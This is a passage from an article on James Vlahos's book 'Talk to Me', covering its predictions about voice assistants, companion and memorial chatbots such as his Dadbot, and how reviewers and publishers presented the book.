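This makes his worry more serious because it now applies to ordinary web searches as well as to questions put to a speaker. It is also milder in one respect, because a screen can show sources beside an answer for readers to check, while a listener would have to ask for them. Many readers won't check, so the websites that supplied the information lose visitors and advertising money. Vlahos wrote mainly about what the public might lose, but a gatekeeper that takes visitors away from its sources may eventually have fewer good sources to draw on.

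Vlahos's prediction that worries about fake news would give way to worries about censorship looks only partly right. He imagined a company picking the best answer from those that people had already written. A language model composes a new answer, which can be false even though no person wrote it and no editor chose it. People therefore still have reason to worry about whether what an AI says is true, as well as about who decides what it may say.

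### Company for children and the old

Vlahos called children and older people "the guinea pigs for voice computing". Many older people are often alone, and families were starting to use assistants as a kind of babysitter, to remind a parent to take medicine or to check in from a distance. He warned that young children and people with dementia may not understand that the machine isn't alive. Cortana's designers defended their assistant by saying it never pretends to be human, but that defense is weakest for these users.

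Vlahos presented the loss of human company as a "dark scenario" rather than a forecast. He saw a hopeful side too, since people who have to spend hours with computers anyway could do so in a more human way.

Amazon now openly aims Alexa at both children and older people. It sells an Echo Dot for children, with a year's subscription to its children's service, for $109.99. Visconti said that by voice alone, children could get help with homework, and older people could get help remembering their medicine and booking medical appointments. These uses are practical, though, and don't necessarily make Alexa a friend.

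Chatbots provide better evidence of attachment. The University of Georgia's *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?*, an article on memorial chatbots, reports that many users choose general companion platforms, whose purpose is to provide a character to talk to. These services have customers, which bears out Vlahos's claim that people would look to computers for company. SmarterChild's teenage users had already shown that people don't need to hear a voice for this.

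Vlahos called therapy one of the most promising uses of the technology. His main example was Woebot, an app that offered techniques from cognitive behavioral therapy through text messages. Its founder, the psychologist Alison Darcy, accepted that human therapists are better but said many people can't face seeing one or need help in the middle of the night. A study her company funded reported that users' symptoms of depression fell significantly. Vlahos worried that such a program might comfort people with serious problems just enough to keep them from seeking proper treatment.

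It is much harder to establish whether chatbots cause people to see less of one another. Lonely people have more reason to use a companion chatbot, so a survey that found users lonelier than average would not show that the chatbot had made them lonelier. Researchers would need to compare similar people who do and don't use one over a long time. Vlahos was right that people would form attachments to chatbots, but his dark scenario remains unproven.

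### A personality for each user

In 2019 everyone got the same Siri. Apple, Google and Amazon had made their assistants' characters broadly likable to please as many people as possible. Speaking to The Verge, Vlahos predicted that the companies would eventually do what television had done and offer different things to different people, until "my assistant is not the same as your assistant". He thought they would have to be careful, because a character meant for a particular group could easily become a stereotype.

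His most striking evidence was a Google patent, No. 8,996,429, called "Methods and Systems for Robot Personality Development". In the book excerpt in Discover, Vlahos explains that the robot would build a profile of the user's personality and preferences from their calendar, email, text messages, documents, social networks, photos and television viewing. It would also infer what the user was feeling and wanted at that moment, and use all this to choose the best personality to present, one that might be "unique or even idiosyncratic to that robot".

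Vlahos called this technology "far from reality" but took the patent seriously because two respected computer scientists, Thor Lewis and Anthony Francis, had written it for Google. That is rather weak evidence of what Google intended, because companies patent many things they never make. Meta, for instance, has a patent on using AI to simulate a dead person's social media activity, but said it had no plans to go ahead, according to the University of Georgia article.

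Apple has now built something like the first half of the patent. Siri AI uses a new index of the user's data and can draw on messages, calendar events and whatever is on the screen. Apple has made less progress on the second half, in which the assistant develops a character to suit its user. On some iPhones, people can set how fast Siri talks and how expressive it sounds, but Siri does not develop a different character for each user.

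The prediction that personalities would become more varied has largely come true, but by a simpler method. With a language model, nobody has to write each character by hand. A user can ask for a blunt or playful manner in one sentence, and people who make companions modeled on dead relatives go much further. Users do much of the tailoring that the book and the patent assigned to companies. This is also less intrusive, since users can get an assistant that makes jokes without handing over their email.

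### The Dadbot

The book's most personal prediction is that a program could preserve something of a person who has died. Vlahos tried this with his own father, John. In 2016 doctors found that John had stage IV lung cancer, and Vlahos began recording his father's life story. Over nearly a dozen sessions, John talked about his ancestors in Greece, his childhood in a California farm town, his work as a lawyer and his family. The transcripts came to more than 90,000 words on 203 single-spaced pages, so nobody was likely to read them for pleasure.

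Vlahos already knew of a tool that could help. According to *James Vlahos of Hereafter AI Discusses Avatars That Preserve the Memories* (2020), he had reported on PullString, a company that was making a talking Barbie doll. Its software let people without programming skills write interactive characters. As he explains in Texas Public Radio's *Creating A 'Dadbot' To Talk With A Dead Father* (2017), he typed a line for the bot to say, then listed every response he could think of. Each response led to another line. The finished Dadbot had more than 3,000 lines, enough for hours of conversation without repetition. It sent text messages and could play recordings of John telling jokes or singing. When Vlahos asked it for a song during the interview, it played his father singing a University of California football song.

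Vlahos said he was under no delusion that the chatbot was a robot version of his father, whose death the family still had to mourn. He said it shared nice memories and brought his father to life "in little vivid ways". One reason he gave for making it was that it was better than nothing. At the time he used it about once a week, and it usually left him smiling or tearful. In a later MyJoyOnline feature, *The man who turned his dead father into a chatbot*, he calls it a "wonderful interactive compendium" that did not remove the pain of his loss. In 2019, after finishing the book, he founded HereAfter AI, a company that lets other people make similar chatbots.

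He also expected virtual immortality to become a business, "potentially a huge one". Several companies have tried, but StoryFile, a competitor of HereAfter, soon filed for bankruptcy protection, owing about $4.5 million, Fortune (2024) reports. It was setting up a system to give families access to their recordings if it closed. DeepBrain AI, a South Korean company, charged up to $50,000 for a video likeness. Many people now use cheaper companion chatbots that are not designed specifically for grief. CU Boulder (2025) reports that Jed Brubaker, an information scientist there, expects people to routinely create AI agents to represent them after death, and that he and his students were already testing "AI ghosts". Vlahos was clearly right about what the technology can do, but the huge business he thought possible has not yet appeared.

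The Dadbot could play John's recordings and repeat lines that Vlahos had written from the interviews, but it could not answer a question Vlahos had not foreseen. Eternos, another company in the field, used large language models to create a likeness of a man named Bommer, who was preparing for his death. Newer programs like this one can respond to almost anything, including questions the person never considered, but the family may have no way to tell whether the person would have agreed with the answer.

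More realism could make this harder on the bereaved. The psychologist Laverne Antrobus told MyJoyOnline that hearing a dead relative's voice could be "quite discombobulating", and that people should feel fairly steady before they try it. Vlahos thought it would soon be possible to put on a headset and meet a dead parent face to face, but he wrote that this was "far more realism than I would ever want".

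## How reviewers received the book

Reviewers mostly liked *Talk to Me*, but few publications covered it and most of the reviews are short. The professional reviews appeared in Publishers Weekly, the New York Times, strategy+business and the Indian newspaper Business Standard. Kirkus, Booklist and Library Journal, which American librarians consult when they choose books, do not seem to have reviewed it, and neither do British newspapers or academic journals. Some of the sharpest criticism came from ordinary readers.

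### Praise for the explanations

The reviewers agreed most about how clearly Vlahos explains the technology. Publishers Weekly, a trade magazine for booksellers and librarians, credited him with a talent for making technical matters "easily understandable and intriguing". Kinni wrote in strategy+business that the book does "a terrific job" of explaining why voice computing is so promising. He said it was the first nontechnical book he had seen on the subject and called it a must-read for anyone interested in the subject.

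In the Business Standard review *'Talk to Me' explains a paradigm shift*, Balakrishnan thought the book suited people already experimenting with Google Home or an Amazon Echo. Vlahos's British publisher quotes Balakrishnan as saying that it "artfully mixes" the history of the key technologies with an account of what they do. Balakrishnan also hoped that officials at India's defense and IT ministries were paying attention. According to the review's subheading, Vlahos explains why such innovations come only from American companies. Part of the explanation is probably that the US Defense Department paid for much of the research behind Siri, which would also account for Balakrishnan's mention of a defense ministry.

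The reviewers' agreement is strong evidence that the book is clear, since they can judge clarity just by reading. It is weaker evidence that the explanations are accurate, because some of the people praising them were new to the subject. The blogger at POTs and PANs, who called the book "a great introduction", admitted having known little about computer speech.

The book's explanations seem to have lasted, though. In May 2024, well after ChatGPT arrived, a reader on Goodreads called the chapter "Rule Breakers" one of the best plain-language accounts of deep neural networks. The chapter starts with the Mark I Perceptron, a huge and mostly mechanical machine that Frank Rosenblatt built in the 1950s. The reader remarked that the early researchers had the main ideas and lacked only the computing power.

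### The Dadbot

The New York Times reviewer was more interested in the Dadbot than in the technology. The review, which also ran in the Star Tribune's *Business Bookshelf* (2019) that May, devotes the first four of its ten sentences to Vlahos and his father. The reviewer calls the history of the assistants "well researched and reported". The reviewer also finds the stories of ELIZA and of a "magic-obsessed teenager" who grew up to help create Siri fascinating, but says they "pale" beside the psychological questions that the Dadbot raises.

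This is a complaint about proportion. The same reviewer describes the Dadbot as "tangential to most of" the book, so the subject the Times found most interesting gets only a small share of the pages. Publishers Weekly's reviewer didn't mention the Dadbot, but did mention Edison's dolls, ELIZA and Mattel's talking Barbie.

Readers were divided too. In May 2019 one thought the book better than most of its kind because Vlahos saved the Dadbot for the end instead of making everything revolve around it. Another, who complained in April 2020 that the book was "too big and too boring", liked the Dadbot ending best but felt it didn't fit with the rest.

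The second reader was also tired of descriptions of the meeting rooms of the people who built the assistants, and the book does rely heavily on interviews with them. The reader's claim that Vlahos offers no opinions of his own seems wrong, since he calls voice computing "a watershed moment in human history".

The Times reviewer's preference looks better in hindsight. Much of the book's corporate history describes assistants that their makers have since dropped or rebuilt, while how chatbots modeled on the dead affect the bereaved has become a practical question.

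### Doubts about the prediction

No professional reviewer is known to have rejected the book's central prediction. Publishers Weekly's reviewer wrote that Vlahos "convincingly argues" that a technological disruption of historic size is under way, but the review is a single paragraph, mostly summary, and the reviewer doesn't explain why the argument is convincing. After mentioning the risks to privacy, the reviewer expected readers to finish with "perhaps some apprehension" toward their favorite assistant. The Times reviewer assumed that computers were on the verge of real conversation.

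Kinni, writing in strategy+business, gave the prediction the most thought. He agreed that voice was the simplest and most natural way yet invented to use technology, but he found Vlahos's "fanciful future" barely evident in his own muted smart speaker. When he unmuted it to ask for the weather forecast or a Grateful Dead jam, he got "a glimmer" of how valuable it might become. He concluded that companies still had to work out the new uses and introduce them successfully.

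Test results from the same period support some of his doubts. *Voice Revolution* (Shih 2020), the opening chapter of an American Library Association report on voice assistants, describes a test in which the investment firm Loup Ventures asked each assistant 800 questions. In August 2019, Google Assistant, Siri and Alexa all understood more than 99 percent of the questions, but Google Assistant answered 93 percent correctly, Siri 83 percent and Alexa 80 percent. Alexa had answered only 34 percent correctly in February 2017, so assistants were getting much better at single questions.

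Voice assistants were not obviously getting better at conversation. Shih reports that the second winner of the Alexa Prize, a 2018 team from the University of California, Davis, averaged 9 minutes and 59 seconds per conversation, slightly less than the first winner. Kinni was therefore right that nobody could yet have a proper conversation with Siri or Alexa. But more correct answers would not have removed the distrust that led him to keep his speaker on mute.

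The blogger at POTs and PANs believed Vlahos's prediction but didn't welcome it. After reading the book, the blogger expected search engines to become obsolete and web advertising to suffer, since people were unlikely to sit through many spoken advertisements. The company that provided the voice would "choreograph our entire web experience", probably for profit. The blogger found these consequences the most interesting part of the book, but ended by saying that someone might have to pry the keyboard "from my cold, dead hands". Even a reader convinced by Vlahos wanted to keep typing, so ease of use alone may not decide whether people switch to voice.

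*Talk to Me by James Vlahos*, a review by a school librarian, focused more on the personalities of assistants. As evidence that people treat software as a person, the librarian cited Clippy, the animated paper clip that offered help in Microsoft's office programs, and called it annoying. Clippy is a good example of people reacting emotionally to software, but it is poor support for Vlahos's claim that they will grow attached to it.

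The most direct objections to the prediction came from readers on Goodreads, where most comments are favorable. In August 2019 one reader recommended Vlahos but thought that he "over-sells the potential of conversational interfaces", particularly in the introduction. In January 2023 another made much the same complaint about the opening chapter but felt that the tone evened out later. Neither explained the objection in any detail. Publishers Weekly, the Times and Kinni did not address whether people would choose speech over a screen once speech worked well, which is the part of the prediction that has held up least well.

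### What the publishers quoted

The British publisher's page for Vlahos makes the Times notice look more enthusiastic than it was. It quotes the notice as "A deep history ... well researched and reported", ending with credit to Vlahos for a deep understanding of the technology. In the Star Tribune text, "deep history" comes straight after the remark that the Dadbot is tangential to most of the book, and the ellipsis replaces the rest of that sentence and another about Google and Apple. The quotation stops just before "But the shadow of the Dadbot looms throughout", so it omits the comparison in which the histories pale.

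Two other pages quote even less of the Times review. The listing for Vlahos on NetGalley, a site that offers advance copies to reviewers, and Penguin's page for the e-book both include only the words about research and understanding. The praise is genuine, and publishers normally select the best lines, but someone who saw only these extracts would think that the Times reviewer admired the history above everything else in the book.

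The strategy+business quotation leaves out much more. It opens with the magazine's subheading, which calls the book a good starting point for businesses, then skips to Kinni's next-to-last paragraph. An ellipsis replaces nearly the whole review, including the muted speaker and Kinni's judgment that voice technology was clearly far from its ideal state.

The publisher did keep Publishers Weekly's phrase about apprehension. Keeping it does the publisher no harm, since people who feel uneasy about talking machines have a reason to buy a book about them.

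### Endorsements from people with a connection to the book

Publishers gather endorsements to help sell a book, so unlike reviews, they are all favorable. An American bookseller's page for Vlahos's book lists six, at least three of them from people connected to the author or his subject.

Nicholas Thompson, who called the book "dynamite", was editor-in-chief of Wired. Vlahos wrote for the magazine, which had run a cover story about his work on the Dadbot. Tom Gruber, who called it "a thoughtful and enjoyable read", co-created Siri, and the book describes his work. Oren Jacob, who called it "a must read", ran PullString, whose software Vlahos used to build the Dadbot.

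Gruber's endorsement is the most useful of the three because he worked on Siri and would have noticed serious mistakes in the book's account of it. His approval is therefore some evidence that Vlahos got that story right. It is much weaker support for the prediction, because when Gruber calls conversational AI "a genuine paradigm shift", he is praising a technology he helped invent.

The other three endorsers were the technology writers Martin Ford and Scott Galloway and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Galloway's claim that the "baton of disruption" had already passed from the smartphone to voice was premature. Kurzweil wrote that Vlahos presents "the promise and peril" of voice computing, but the British publisher left out that sentence. It kept Ford's mention of "opportunities and risks", so it probably made the cut to save space, not to hide the dangers. It also dropped Jacob's endorsement.

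### Later uses of the book

Librarians and researchers took most interest in what Vlahos says about finding information. When the book was new, the research-news blog beSpacific asked whether the Siri model would soon replace search engines. It reproduced a passage about William Tunstall-Pedoe's vision of computers that answer a question in a single pass. The passage also reports that smart speaker ownership in American households grew by 78 percent in 2018. This growth doesn't show whether people had stopped using search engines.

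The American Library Association's report appeared in the spring of 2020. Shih opens the first chapter with Vlahos's line that voice lets people "command an army of digital helpers", but drops the concierges, housekeepers and butlers from his list of helpers and keeps the librarians. The chapter also uses the book as a historical source, citing it for early sales of the Amazon Echo and for Apple's HomePod, a smart speaker.

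Later in the chapter, Shih warns about "one-shot answers", a concern very close to Vlahos's about single spoken replies. Shih's example is Alexa Answers, a program Amazon launched in September 2019, in which customers wrote replies of up to 300 characters to questions Alexa couldn't handle. Testers found that some replies were wrong or silly and some contained advertising. Alexa introduced these replies with "according to an Amazon customer", but a listener could not tell whether the customer had copied the reply from somewhere else.

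Vlahos worried mainly about the power of a company that picks the best answer from many. Shih's example adds a more ordinary risk, that the company may not have a good answer to pick. The example also gives librarians a practical reason to care about the argument, since Shih notes that children increasingly treat assistants as a reliable source of knowledge.

Tobias Dengel's *The Sound of the Future* (2023), published four years after *Talk to Me*, has much the same thesis. Kirkus Reviews describes it as an introduction to "an emerging new paradigm" and notes that people had been giving spoken commands to their devices for years. Dengel argued that the technology was now ready to become transformative, so the change Vlahos had announced was still a forecast in 2023.
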